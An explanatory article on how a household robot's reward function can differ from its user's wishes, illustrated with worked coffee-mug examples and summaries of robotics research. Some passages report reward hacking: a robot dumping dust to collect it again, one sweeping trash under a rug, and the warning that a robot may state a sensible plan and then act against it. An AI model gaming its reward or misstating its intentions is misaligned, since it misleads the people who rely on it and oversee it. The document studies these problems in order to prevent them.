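# When a household robot's reward function differs from what its user wants

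## What does it mean for a user and a household robot to have different reward functions?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or course of action. Engineers program a robot to make that number as large as possible, or train it until it mostly does. In a home, the number is supposed to represent what the residents want, but sometimes it does so poorly. Suppose someone at a desk asks a household robot to bring a full mug of coffee from the kitchen. The robot carries the mug straight to the desk, passing over an open laptop, and sets it down eight seconds later without spilling. The robot has done what the person asked, but the person would much rather have waited a little longer and had the coffee go around the laptop.

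*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses a common example in robotics, carrying a mug, to show how much can matter even in a small job, including the efficiency of the movement, the angle of the mug and the distance from the user's belongings. The request "Bring me the coffee" doesn't specify how much each of these counts. The user and the robot have different reward functions when the robot's software weighs these factors differently from the user.

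### From movements to a number

The state of the robot and the room at any moment consists of the positions of the arm, the mug and the laptop, and how full the mug is. An action is one move the robot can make from that state, such as turning its wrist by two degrees. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from the kitchen counter to the desk. A policy is the rule or trained network that picks an action in each state, and so determines which trajectory the robot follows.

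To score a trajectory, an engineer picks some features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as the time taken. Each feature gets a weight, the number saying how much one unit of it adds to the reward or takes away. A common form of reward function simply adds these up:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × F₁ + w₂ × F₂ + …

Here F₁ is the total of the first feature over the whole trajectory and w₁ is its weight. Bobu and colleagues instead assign a reward to each state and have the robot maximise the expected sum over time. If each state's reward is a weighted sum of features, adding up these rewards over the trajectory gives the formula above.

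Two features are enough for the mug. One is the length of the delivery in seconds. The other is how many of those seconds the mug spends within 30 centimetres of the laptop. Say the user's weights are −1 and −5, so that each second near the laptop carries a penalty worth five seconds of waiting, while the robot's weights are −1 and −1. The robot can go straight to the desk or go round. (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic short.)

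| Route | Total time | Time near laptop | Reward with the robot's weights | Reward with the user's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8 s | 3 s | −11 | −23 |
| Detour | 12 s | 0 s | −12 | −12 |

The direct route scores 1 point higher than the detour under the robot's weights, but 11 points lower under the user's. Both reward functions penalize the same two features, delay and closeness to the laptop. They differ in only one weight, but on this errand that difference leads the robot to carry the coffee over the keyboard.

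The linear form assumes that the third second near the laptop is exactly as bad as the first, and that a large enough saving of time can make up for any amount of risk. Not every user would accept this. Someone who thinks a full mug should never cross a keyboard, however long the detour, does not have a reward function of this form. An engineer can approximate that preference by adding a feature that equals 1 if the mug crosses the keyboard and 0 otherwise, with a very large negative weight, but only if the engineer thinks to include it.

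### Intended reward, optimised reward and regret

The intended reward is the reward function that would rank the robot's possible behaviours as the user does. It is partly a fiction, since people change their minds and contradict themselves, but we need it as a standard to compare the robot against. The optimised reward is the one the robot pursues, or the one its engineers trained it on. Reward misspecification is a difference between the two that can lead to behaviour the user does not want.

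Many differences go unnoticed. If the robot's second weight were −4, it would still be wrong from the user's point of view, but the direct route would score −20 and the detour −12, so the robot would take the detour. The user would have no reason to suspect a difference until it changed what the robot did on some other errand.

Regret is the intended reward lost when the robot doesn't choose the best available action. For the mug, that is −12 − (−23) = 11. Since the user's weight on time is −1 per second, the robot's choice was as bad for the user as eleven extra seconds of waiting. Regret is always calculated with the intended reward. It would be zero under the robot's own weights, since they rank the direct route as the best available.

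The optimised reward can also count the wrong thing altogether. Bobu and colleagues repeat a well-known case in which a robot is rewarded for the amount of dust it collects off the floor. The best policy for that reward is to dump the dust and sweep it up again. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example, in which a cleaning robot sweeps trash under the rug, and lists it as a form of deception. The behaviour need not involve deception, because a reward that counts only visible trash already favours hiding it.

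### Wrong reward, missing skill or mistaken perception

A mug passing over a laptop does not prove that the robot has the wrong weights. Sinha and colleagues describe alignment as a question of whether a robot *should* do something in the eyes of the people affected, as opposed to whether it *could*. That separates aims from skill, and perception has to come in as well. The same eight-second trip over the keyboard can have any of these causes:

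- **Wrong reward.** The robot sees the laptop and could go round it, but its weight on closeness is −1, so the direct route scores higher.
- **Missing skill.** The robot has the user's weights, but its base cannot get through the gap between the desk and the sofa. The direct route is the only one it can complete.
- **Mistaken perception.** The robot has the user's weights and fits through the gap, but in poor light its vision software labels the open laptop a magazine. It then counts no seconds near a laptop, and the direct route scores −8 against −12.

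Regret does not distinguish between these cases. It is 11 for both the supposed magazine and the wrong weights, although the weights are perfect in the magazine case. For the narrow gap it is zero, provided that "available" means available to this robot, but the user is just as unhappy.

Changing the room is a better way to find out why a robot carries coffee over a laptop. If the robot starts going around the laptop after someone moves the sofa, the problem was skill, and if it does so after someone turns on a lamp, the problem was perception. A robot that still carries the coffee over the laptop in good light and with a clear path probably has the wrong reward, though a real robot may have more than one of these faults at once. The faults need very different repairs. Extra practice will help a robot that cannot manage the turn, but it will only make a robot with the wrong reward weights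 faster at carrying coffee over the laptop.

Real cases are often less clear than the mug example. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that picks up a bag of chips with a forceful grip and crushes the contents. They classify this as misalignment because the plan was right but the execution went against what people want. That fits a robot whose training rewarded only a secure grip, but it fits less well if the robot's hand has no sense of touch and cannot tell a firm grip from a crushing one. The user can't settle the matter by asking the robot to state its plan, because, as Sinha and colleagues warn, a robot may produce a sensible-sounding plan and then act against it.

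### What a person's choices reveal about their reward

Nobody can read the user's weights off directly, so a robot has to estimate them from what the user does, and people do not always do what suits them best. They hurry, or their hand slips. The noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann-rational model, makes room for this. It says that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of reward:

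P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × R(trajectory))

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they choose the best option nearly every time.

Suppose the user takes hold of the robot's arm and guides the mug to the desk to show how it should go. Their own weights give the detour −12 and the direct route −23. With β = 0.2, the chance that they demonstrate the detour is

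exp(−2.4) / (exp(−2.4) + exp(−4.6)) = 0.0907 / (0.0907 + 0.0101) ≈ 0.90.

So about one demonstration in ten goes straight over the laptop, even though the user would rather it did not. With β = 1, fewer than one in fifty thousand do. Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, so doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. An observer who sees only the user's choices therefore cannot distinguish strong preferences from careful choosing.

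Inverse reinforcement learning does this calculation in reverse. It starts from observed behaviour, usually demonstrations, and infers the reward function that would make the behaviour likely. Suppose the robot's software allows two possibilities for the user's weight on closeness, −5 and −1, and starts by giving them equal probability. If the weight is −5, the user demonstrates the detour with probability 0.90. If it is −1, the two routes are almost equally good and the probability is 0.45. One demonstrated detour is therefore twice as likely under −5, and the probability of −5 rises from one half to two thirds. A second detour raises it to 0.80 and a third to 0.89. A slip changes the probability more than a careful demonstration does. If the first demonstration goes straight over the laptop instead, the probability of −5 falls to 0.15, and it takes three detours to bring it back above one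 half.

The inference depends on the features the robot uses to describe the world. Bobu and colleagues point out that people demonstrate a task according to what they notice and care about, while the robot interprets the demonstration through its own list of features. If the user went round the desk to avoid a sleeping cat, and the robot has no feature for cats, it will attribute the detour to the laptop and give the laptop the wrong weight.

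### Where the reward sits in the home robots of 2026

In some robots the reward function is written directly in code. A planner, which is software that compares possible trajectories before the robot moves, scores each one using weights an engineer has set for time, closeness to objects and so on. (Engineers often write the reward as a cost to minimize, which is the same thing with the sign flipped.) Anyone with access to the code can look up the weights and change them.

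Other robots learn the reward from a person. The person can give demonstrations, and Bobu and colleagues also list corrections, remote operation, comparisons between pairs of behaviours and rankings of trajectories. They argue that reward learning captures why a behaviour is good, so what the robot learns carries over better to a new room. But it needs a lot of data and a model of how people choose, such as the noisily rational model.

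A newer approach uses the reward only during training. Engineers fine-tune a robot that already has basic skills with scores from a visual reward model, a trained network that grades each attempt based on camera images and a written instruction.

Some robots have no explicit reward function. A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, and engineers commonly train such models to imitate recorded demonstrations. The network learns to move as the demonstrators moved, including how they balanced speed and care, but it has no reward weight for closeness to laptops. Bobu and colleagues note that imitation also copies the demonstrators' mistakes and generalises poorly to unfamiliar situations. For a robot of this kind, "the robot's reward function" is shorthand for the trade-offs in its behaviour, which an observer has to infer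 much as the robot would infer a user's. A single robot can also combine both approaches, using a hand-written reward function for driving between rooms and an imitation-trained network for its arm.

People still make many of the choices for robots that clean homes. *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (CBS News) reports that remote technicians supervise the AI in humanoid cleaners from Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, whose chief executive expects to phase the technicians out around 2028 or 2029. *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an account of a remotely piloted Tau robot that cleaned a reporter's apartment but left taps dripping and knocked things over, though the company says the robot can already vacuum and mop without help. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home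 trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that the first hundred units of another home humanoid, the SeeLight S1, have entered household testing in China.

If a robot leaves a tap dripping while a pilot is controlling it remotely, that is weak evidence about anybody's reward function. The pilot may not have seen the drip through the cameras, or the robot's claw may not have been able to close the tap. But robots can keep the pilots' habits after the pilots are no longer needed. Tau sets its prices with data collection in mind, as MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) reports, and it trains its models on the recordings. Min (2026) reports in *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* that a session lasts one hour. A pilot with an hour to cover an apartment has some reason to favour speed over care, and a model that imitates the recordings may learn that preference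 without any engineer having chosen it.

Tau's chief executive told CBS News that the robots will first learn to imitate human performance and then to exceed it. Imitation needs only examples, but to train a robot to do better than its examples, the company will need some way to score one cleaning above another. Somebody will then have to decide how to weigh a dripping tap against the time saved.

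## How does a change in the weights change what the robot does?

In the first mug example, a weight of −1 on closeness sent the coffee over the laptop, while a weight of −4, also wrong, did not. A slightly larger example shows exactly where the change happens. (The figures are again invented.)

The robot is carrying a full mug to the desk, and its reward now counts three features: time, the chance of a spill, and interruptions of the user. The user's penalties are 1 for every ten seconds, 1 for every percentage point of spill risk, and 2 for every interruption. The robot's penalties are the same, except that each percentage point of spill risk counts for 0.2 instead of 1.

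| Option | Time | Spill risk | Interruptions | User's reward | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: go straight past the laptop | 20 s | 5% | 0 | −7 | −3 |
| B: go around the laptop | 30 s | 1% | 0 | −4 | −3.2 |
| C: ask the user to move the laptop | 45 s | 0% | 1 | −6.5 | −6.5 |

Under the user's weights, route A scores −2 for time and −5 for risk, a total of −7. Route B scores −3 and −1, a total of −4, and asking scores −4.5 for time and −2 for the interruption, a total of −6.5. Route B is therefore best for the user. The robot takes route A because its spill penalty is lower, so it scores the risk on that route at only −1. The regret is −4 − (−7) = 3, which is as bad for the user as thirty extra seconds of waiting.

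The penalties are easier to judge when a spill is compared with waiting time. With a penalty of 1 per percentage point, a certain spill has a penalty of 100, the same as waiting 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. The robot's penalty of 0.2 makes the same spill equal to a little over three minutes of waiting. With one mug a day, route A leads to about 18 spills a year and route B to about 4.

### Where the choice switches

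Let s be the spill penalty per percentage point, and leave the other penalties alone. The three options then score

A = −2 − 5s, B = −3 − s, C = −6.5.

The robot takes route A when s is below 0.25, takes route B when s is between 0.25 and 3.5, and asks the user when s is above 3.5. Routes A and B tie when −2 − 5s = −3 − s, which gives s = 0.25. Route B takes ten seconds longer, which lowers its reward by 1, and removes four percentage points of risk, so it is better than route A only if the penalty for each point is more than 0.25. Route B and asking tie when −3 − s = −6.5, which gives s = 3.5. Route A and asking tie at s = 0.9, but route B has a higher reward than either at that value.

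A robot with a spill penalty of 0.3 therefore has the wrong weight but still takes the right route, as does a robot with a penalty of 3, which is three times too high. The highest penalty that produces route B is fourteen times the lowest, and an engineer could watch a thousand deliveries in this kitchen without learning where in that range the robot's penalty falls.

The regret does not grow steadily with the error either. Robots with weights of 0.01 and 0.24 both take route A, which gives a regret of 3. Raising the weight from 0.24 to 0.26 reduces the regret to 0, and raising it further to 1 has no effect.

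When the robot wrongly takes route A, the regret is four times the distance between the user's spill penalty and the switching point, which here is 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 3. The robot's own weight only determines which route it takes. This limits the harm from small errors. If the user's true penalty were 0.3 and the robot's were 0.2, the robot would take the wrong route and spill five times as often, but the regret would be only 0.2, because such a user barely prefers route B.

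Only the ratios between the weights affect what a robot does if it always takes the highest-scoring option. If we multiply the robot's three penalties by five, to 5 per ten seconds, 1 per percentage point and 10 per interruption, its scores become −15, −16 and −32.5, and the ranking stays the same. Its spill penalty now equals the user's, but its penalties for time and interruptions are too high. Undervaluing spills and overvaluing everything else are therefore two descriptions of the same fault.

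### The same robot in a second kitchen

In another kitchen, a table stands in the way, so route B, which goes around the laptop, takes 40 seconds instead of 30 and scores −4 − s. It ties with route A at s = 0.5 and with asking at s = 2.5. The user still prefers route B (−5) to asking (−6.5) or route A (−7).

The robot at 0.3 behaved perfectly in the first kitchen, but with the same weights it now scores route A at −3.5 and route B at −4.3, so it carries the coffee past the laptop, for a regret of 2. The over-cautious robot at 3 also fails. It scores route B at −7, so it stops and asks, for a regret of 1.5.

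An error in the interruption penalty can stay hidden even more completely. Suppose a robot has the user's penalties for time and spills but none for interruptions. In the first kitchen asking would score −4.5, still worse than −4 for route B, so the robot never asks. In the second kitchen route B scores −5, and the robot pesters the user every time. A test in one room can show that a robot behaves well there, but it cannot show that the weights are right. (How to compare two reward functions across all rooms at once is a separate problem.)

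*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) points out that no setting of the weights in a weighted sum can select certain compromises. For example, the first kitchen could have a route D that takes 26 seconds with a 3.5% risk. It would be faster than route B and safer than route A, and some users might well want it. But route D beats route A only when the spill penalty s is above 0.4, and beats route B only when s is below 0.16. No value of s meets both conditions, and rescaling the time penalty doesn't help.

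### Weights in simulated care

The mug robot adds up three scores each time it chooses. Many robots instead learn by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a reward, so the weights do their work during training. Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, built a simulator for this kind of training. Robot arms in it help a simulated person with six tasks, including feeding, drinking and bathing in bed. At every time step the software adds a reward for progress on the task to a "preference reward", which subtracts up to seven weighted penalties:

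| What the robot loses reward for | Default weight |
|---|---|
| Moving its hand or hands fast | 0.25 |
| Pressing on the person away from the target | 0.01 |
| Pressing with more than 10 newtons near the target | 0.05 |
| Spilling food or water on the person | 1.0 |
| Food or water entering the mouth fast | 1.0 |
| Clothing pulling on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

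Each penalty has a switch that turns it on or off, depending on the task. The weights mean little without their units. The weight on force is much smaller than the weight on speed, but a robot arm can easily press with tens of newtons, while its hand usually moves at well under a metre per second. If the software uses those units, a stray push of 25 newtons is penalised as much as a hand speed of one metre per second.

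A well-chosen penalty did not guarantee the intended behaviour. In one task, the robot had to lift a person's arm back onto the bed. It often used the thin edge of its tool, which pressed hard on the skin and greatly reduced its reward. Even the best of the four robots that Erickson and colleagues tested succeeded in only 8% of trials. Because the reward already accounted for pressure, the problem was mainly a lack of skill.

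Erickson and colleagues also trained a moving version of the simulated person, and gave it the same reward as the robot. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) instead gave the simulated person both the task reward and the preference reward, and gave the robot only the task reward. They used four sets of preference weights. One set, for someone who hates a mess but doesn't mind a firm touch, had a weight of 10 on spilled food and 0.005 on high force. Another had 1 on spilled food and 5 on high force. The table gives their averages over the four sets for a Sawyer arm feeding the person, with the same training algorithm in both rows.

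| Robot's reward | Person's total reward | Penalty for food off target | Penalty for stray force | Penalty for high force | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the person's | 115.992 | −0.406 | −0.756 | −2.102 | 100% |
| Task only | 109.063 | −2.668 | −1.421 | −4.645 | 98.8% |

With the task-only reward, the robot's success rate at getting food to the mouth hardly changed, but its penalty for food off target was more than six times as large, and its two force penalties roughly doubled. The high-force figure is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives −18.581 for what appears to be the same robot, though every other number matches.

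The experiment compares a robot with the right weights to one whose task-only reward gave the person's preferences no weight, so it does not show what a moderate error would do. Averaging over four users also hides any switching points. The users were trained networks rather than people.

Qin and colleagues then had the robot predict the person's movements and estimate their weights during training. This raised the person's reward to 118.656, slightly above the result with a shared reward. Predicting movements alone accounted for nearly all of the rise, bringing the reward to 118.211. Estimating the weights added little to the total but cut the penalty for food off target from −2.901 to −0.654.

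### Robots that take the weights as an input

If a robot is trained with one fixed set of reward weights, a user who later wants it to be more careful needs it retrained with different weights. Weight-conditioned policies avoid this. *PCHC* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, describes the usual method. During training, the engineers repeatedly draw random non-negative weights that add up to 1 and feed them to the network along with what the robot senses. The same weights determine how much each objective counts in the training update. The network learns different behaviour for different weights, so a user can change them afterwards without retraining.

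Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, tried such a policy on a real Toyota robot in an office, a supermarket and a home kitchen. It takes four weights, for efficiency, distance from objects, distance from people and speed, and a language model sets them from what the user says. These are the averages over five runs in the kitchen:

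| Instruction | Speed | Distance from the person | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 m/s | 1.42 m | 3.26 m |
| Keep away from people | 0.09 m/s | 2.01 m | 3.88 m |
| Be efficient | 0.09 m/s | 1.94 m | 2.96 m |

Asking for more distance worked, but the robot took a longer path and moved much more slowly. Asking for efficiency shortened the path by 9%, as intended, since "efficiency" in this robot's reward means a short path. But the robot also slowed down so much that the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14, based on its average speed. A user who asked for efficiency because they were in a hurry would therefore wait longer.

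The room mattered too, as it did for the mug. The request to keep away from people added 59 centimetres in the kitchen but only 24 in the office. In the supermarket, a request to stay clear of glass bottles added just 12, which Sethuraman and colleagues attribute to the store's layout; a higher weight cannot make the robot take a detour if there is no space for one.

*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues, 2026) probably describes the closest real experiment to the mug. A four-legged robot walks over slopes and steps with two loose boxes stacked on a flat board on its back. Its policy takes two weights that add up to 1, one for moving well and one for keeping the boxes steady. The researchers tried 21 settings in simulation. As the payload weight rose from 0.4 to 1, the robot gradually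 gave up speed for steadiness. Below 0.4, it often dropped the boxes and scored worse on both movement and steadiness. The scores were lower partly because the test ended each trial when a box fell, but a user who wants the boxes delivered still has no reason to choose a payload weight below 0.4.

Namura and colleagues also trained a second network to change the weights as the robot walks. In one run on a real slope, this network set the payload weight to about 0.95 while the robot stood still, 0.5 to 0.7 on flat ground, 0.8 on the way up and 0.9 on the way down. The real robot succeeded in 85% of 80 trials, compared with 67.5% for a robot trained with one fixed set of weights.

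The weights change because different ground calls for different movements, not because anyone's wishes have changed. The second network, which adjusts them, has its own fixed reward for following commands and keeping the boxes in place. In simulation, the robot averaged 69.9% success with adjustable weights, while the best fixed weight for each terrain and load, picked after the fact, would have given 73.8%. The advantage of adjusting the weights is that nobody has to know the terrain beforehand. Namura and colleagues leave liquid loads, such as a full mug, to future work.

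### When changing the weight does not have the expected effect

A network that accepts weights as an input may not respond to them properly. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained weight-conditioned agents to play three computer games, then checked whether raising the weight on an objective raised the agent's score on it. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the score always rises with the weight and −1 if it always falls. In Tetris, the correlations for the three objectives were between 0.695 and 0.874. In Snake, the correlation was 0.959 for the objective about dying, but −0.160 for eating food and −0.655 for eating the remains of other snakes, so raising the weight on eating remains tended to make the agent eat fewer of them. The usual performance measures did not reveal the problem. On one of the most common, an ordinary agent that received no weights outscored the weight-conditioned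 agents in two of the three games.

These tests were on games, and robots may do better or worse. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on simulated walking humanoids with five style weights: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They measured how much each weight changed the behaviour it was meant to control and how much it disturbed the other four.

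The effect of changing a weight depended on how training combined the objectives, which a user would never see. One method combines them into a single reward before the network learns from it. With this method, raising a weight from 0 to 1 in the first of two simulators improved the matching behaviour by about 0.45 on a normalised scale and shifted each of the others by about 0.29. Another method keeps a separate estimate of success for each objective and combines the estimates later. This reduced the shifts in the other behaviours to 0.11, but it also halved the intended effect, to 0.23, and the robot followed its walking commands much less well. In the second simulator, the second method again had smaller side effects, but the two methods performed almost equally well on the walking task.

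Some side effects are unavoidable, because the weights add up to 1 and raising one lowers the rest. A household user who asks for smoother movement, so the robot doesn't spill the coffee, may also get a different walking speed or a wider step.

The range of users in training also matters. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) is a faster successor to Assistive Gym in which the simulated person prefers a certain range of speed and force and dislikes repeated poking. The software gives the robot these ranges and the weight on each preference. It scales the weights to a fixed total, so only their ratios matter. In a deliberately hard test, the researchers trained robots with the five simulated people who had the highest weights on speed, then paired the robots with 625 others. Performance fell clearly, almost entirely because the robots adapted poorly to the new preferences. The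 drop was much smaller when training included more people or a random selection. The robots in the hard test received the correct weights for each new person, but they had rarely trained with similar weights.

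## What happens when the reward leaves out something the user cares about?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer. A reward function that omits the vase scores every trajectory the same as one that gives the vase a weight of zero. So although the engineer never decided that the vase was worthless, the robot behaves as if it were. Amodei and colleagues write that such a reward function may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest of the room.

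A weight of zero is worse than a weight that is too low. The mug robot with a spill penalty of 0.2 undervalued spills, but it would still accept at most half a percentage point of extra spill risk for each second saved. With no spill penalty, it would accept any amount of extra risk to save time. It would take a shortcut that cut the trip from 20 seconds to 19 even if it spilled the coffee nine times out of ten. A crude planner might never find that shortcut, but a better one, which compares many more routes, probably would, so improving the planner can make this robot worse for its user.

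Engineers can penalize the robot for breaking the vase, and the same approach works for any other hazard they think of in advance. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every possible disruption. They also expect accidental changes to be bad on average, because people may already have things roughly as they like them.

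*RLVP* (2026) tested the effect of leaving rules out of the reward, using software agents rather than robots. The agents did system-administration and customer-service tasks under rules that didn't affect whether they succeeded, such as checking a condition before acting. Agents trained only on the outcome learned the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Adding a penalty for violations brought the violation rate close to zero, and the agents still succeeded often and took about as many actions as before.

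The evidence for robots is less direct. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked nine vision-language-action models in simulated kitchens for faults that the usual success test ignores, such as pushing a bystander object more than 5 millimetres or tilting a held object more than 15 degrees. Depending on the model, 38% to 56% of successful runs had at least one of the faults checked for in that task. Many users would not mind a 5-millimetre nudge, and a clumsy robot might make these mistakes even if its training had counted them. Still, a buyer can learn little from a high success rate about anything the success test leaves out.

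### When an incomplete reward leaves the user worse off

A robot with an incomplete reward might still do more good than harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when it eventually does more harm. Their model rests on these assumptions:

- The person cares about a number of attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.
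- The robot's reward rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one.
- The robot keeps going until its reward is as high as the world allows, and nobody changes the reward in the meantime.
- A large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad for the person.

Now choose any level of satisfaction for the person, however low. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push the person below that level. The proof is short:

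1. Consider all the possible states of the world in which the person is at least that satisfied. One of them gives the robot its highest reward. (The last assumption guarantees that such a state exists.)
2. Starting from that state, take away a little of an omitted attribute. This frees some resources, which can go towards an attribute the reward counts.
3. The new state is possible and gives the robot a higher reward. Since the state in step 1 had the highest reward of all the acceptable ones, the new state must be unacceptable.
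4. A robot that raises its reward as far as it can will go past the reward in step 1, and every state beyond that point is unacceptable.

In a small example, a robot divides 60 minutes a day between cleaning and taking care around fragile things. The user's satisfaction is the square root of the cleaning minutes plus the square root of the care minutes. The robot starts with 5 minutes of cleaning and 55 of care, for a satisfaction of 9.65. Its reward counts only cleaning, so day by day it moves minutes from care to cleaning. Satisfaction rises to 10.95 when the two are equal, and a user who reviewed the robot at that point would have seen only improvement. Satisfaction then falls back to 9.65 at 55 minutes of cleaning and ends at 7.75 with no care.

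The loss stops at 7.75 because care cannot drop below zero minutes. The theorem therefore requires an omitted attribute that can get much worse. In a home, a vase can break only once, but a fire or an injury is far worse.

Some of the theorem's other assumptions fit homes better than others. Time, floor space and battery charge are limited, so working faster usually means doing worse on something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the last assumption holds if, among other conditions, each attribute matters less and less as the person gets more of it, which is plausible for cleaning. But a robot can tidy too much, so more is not always better. A robot asked to deliver one mug also stops once it has done so, and a robot that imitates demonstrations may not be maximising a reward. The theorem therefore doesn't predict a disaster from one errand. It fits best when a robot works for months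 under a fixed reward or engineers train it very hard on one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes help. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain for the person. It also helps if the person keeps replacing the reward with one that includes whatever matters most at the moment, provided the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. With both changes, the process ends at the best possible state. However, a robot cannot easily keep a long list of things unchanged when nobody has written them down.

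### Treating the written reward as evidence

An engineer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted in those situations, and stay uncertain about everything else. The calculation resembles inverse reinforcement learning, with the written reward in place of a demonstration:

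P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is one candidate for the intended weights, and P(w) is its probability before the robot considers the written reward. φ is the list of feature totals that the robot produces when it follows the written reward in the engineer's test environment, so w·φ measures how good that behaviour is if w is correct. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function the engineer could have written. β measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. A candidate becomes more likely if, judged by its weights, the written reward does well compared with the others the engineer could have written.

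Suppose the engineer wrote the mug robot's reward while the robot was carrying closed bottles. Nothing could spill, so the spill total in φ is zero whatever reward the engineer wrote. The spill penalty therefore doesn't affect the exponential or Z(w), and each possible penalty is as likely after the calculation as before. Taking the same reward literally would instead set the penalty at zero.

The robot still has to choose a route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan for the worst case: they draw a set of plausible weights, score each trajectory with the weights that make it look worst, and pick the trajectory whose worst score is highest. In the first kitchen, the results depend on how high the spill penalty could be:

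| Option | Worst score, penalty from 0 to 3 | Worst score, penalty from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A: go straight past the laptop | −17 | −22 |
| B: go around the laptop | −6 | −7 |
| C: ask the user to move the laptop | −6.5 | −6.5 |

With a penalty range of 0 to 3, the robot goes around the laptop, as the user wants, even though the engineer forgot about spills. With a range of 0 to 4, it stops and asks, only because the range now includes penalties above 3. The user's true penalty is 1, so asking gives a regret of 2.5. A robot that maximised its average reward over either range, with all penalties equally likely, would have gone around the laptop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues decided against averaging because it is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty.

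The worst case also depends on what the software compares each option with. The table compares them with zero seconds, zero risk and zero interruptions. Suppose the software instead compares each option with route A, with a spill penalty between 0 and 3. Route A then always scores 0, while at worst route B scores −1 (if spills don't matter) and asking scores −4.5. The robot therefore takes route A and carries the coffee past the laptop, even though the options and the uncertainty are the same as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out this problem in their appendix. Comparing with the feature totals from the engineer's test environment worked best for them, but they expect the right comparison to vary with the situation.

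The tests used grid maps. The designer's map contained dirt, grass and a target. The robot's map also had lava on 5% of its squares, which the written reward did not penalise. The robot avoided the lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no feature for lava. It did worse when the written reward relied on software that first sorted each square into one of the known types. This sorting is not a linear function of the sensor readings, so the method had to find linear weights that matched the resulting behaviour and work out how uncertain those weights were.

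The main objection is that a robot planning for the worst case avoids everything new, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. In a home, the robot might refuse to cross a new rug. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, object that the method assumes the written reward is correct in the engineer's test environment. If the engineer tested the robot with full mugs but forgot the spill penalty, the method would treat the omission as evidence that spills don't matter.

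Later methods collect more evidence from the engineer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, the software asks the engineer which of several reward functions they prefer, choosing the most informative questions. This worked substantially better in new environments than inverse reward design alone. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the engineer write a separate reward for each of several environments and then combines them. More recently, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) kept the worst-case idea but applied it to all rewards with a given correlation to the written one. Its agents had higher and steadier average reward than those of an earlier method, ORPO, across a wide range of correlations. Someone still has to decide how wide the set of possible rewards should be, just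 as someone has to choose the upper limit on the spill penalty.

### Reading preferences from the state of a room

The room itself contains evidence too. When a robot arrives in a home, people have been living there for some time, and Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that the things they have left intact or put in order show what they care about. Their algorithm takes a candidate reward function and works out how a noisily rational person with that reward might have behaved before the robot came. It then adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have led to the room as it is now:

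P(room | w) = sum of P(past | w) over every past that ends in this room

The algorithm picks the weights that make the room's observed state most likely. For example, a resident who doesn't care about a vase in a narrow hallway might have a 5% chance of knocking it over each day, and a careful resident a 0.1% chance. After 60 days, the vase would have about a 5% chance of still standing in the careless resident's home and a 94% chance in the careful one's. If both kinds of resident were equally likely at first, an intact vase makes it 95% likely that this one is careful. The robot can infer this without seeing the resident walk down the hallway. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example with a carpet. If the carpet lies on the way to the goal and nobody has trodden on it, the residents have probably been avoiding it on purpose.

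Shah and colleagues tried the algorithm in small grid worlds. One robot's reward had no penalty for breaking vases, but the robot still went around a vase. Another saw two apples in a basket, inferred that the resident wanted apples picked, and picked more. A third found a toy train running and one of two batteries gone. It kept the train supplied with batteries, even though its written reward covered only reaching a door.

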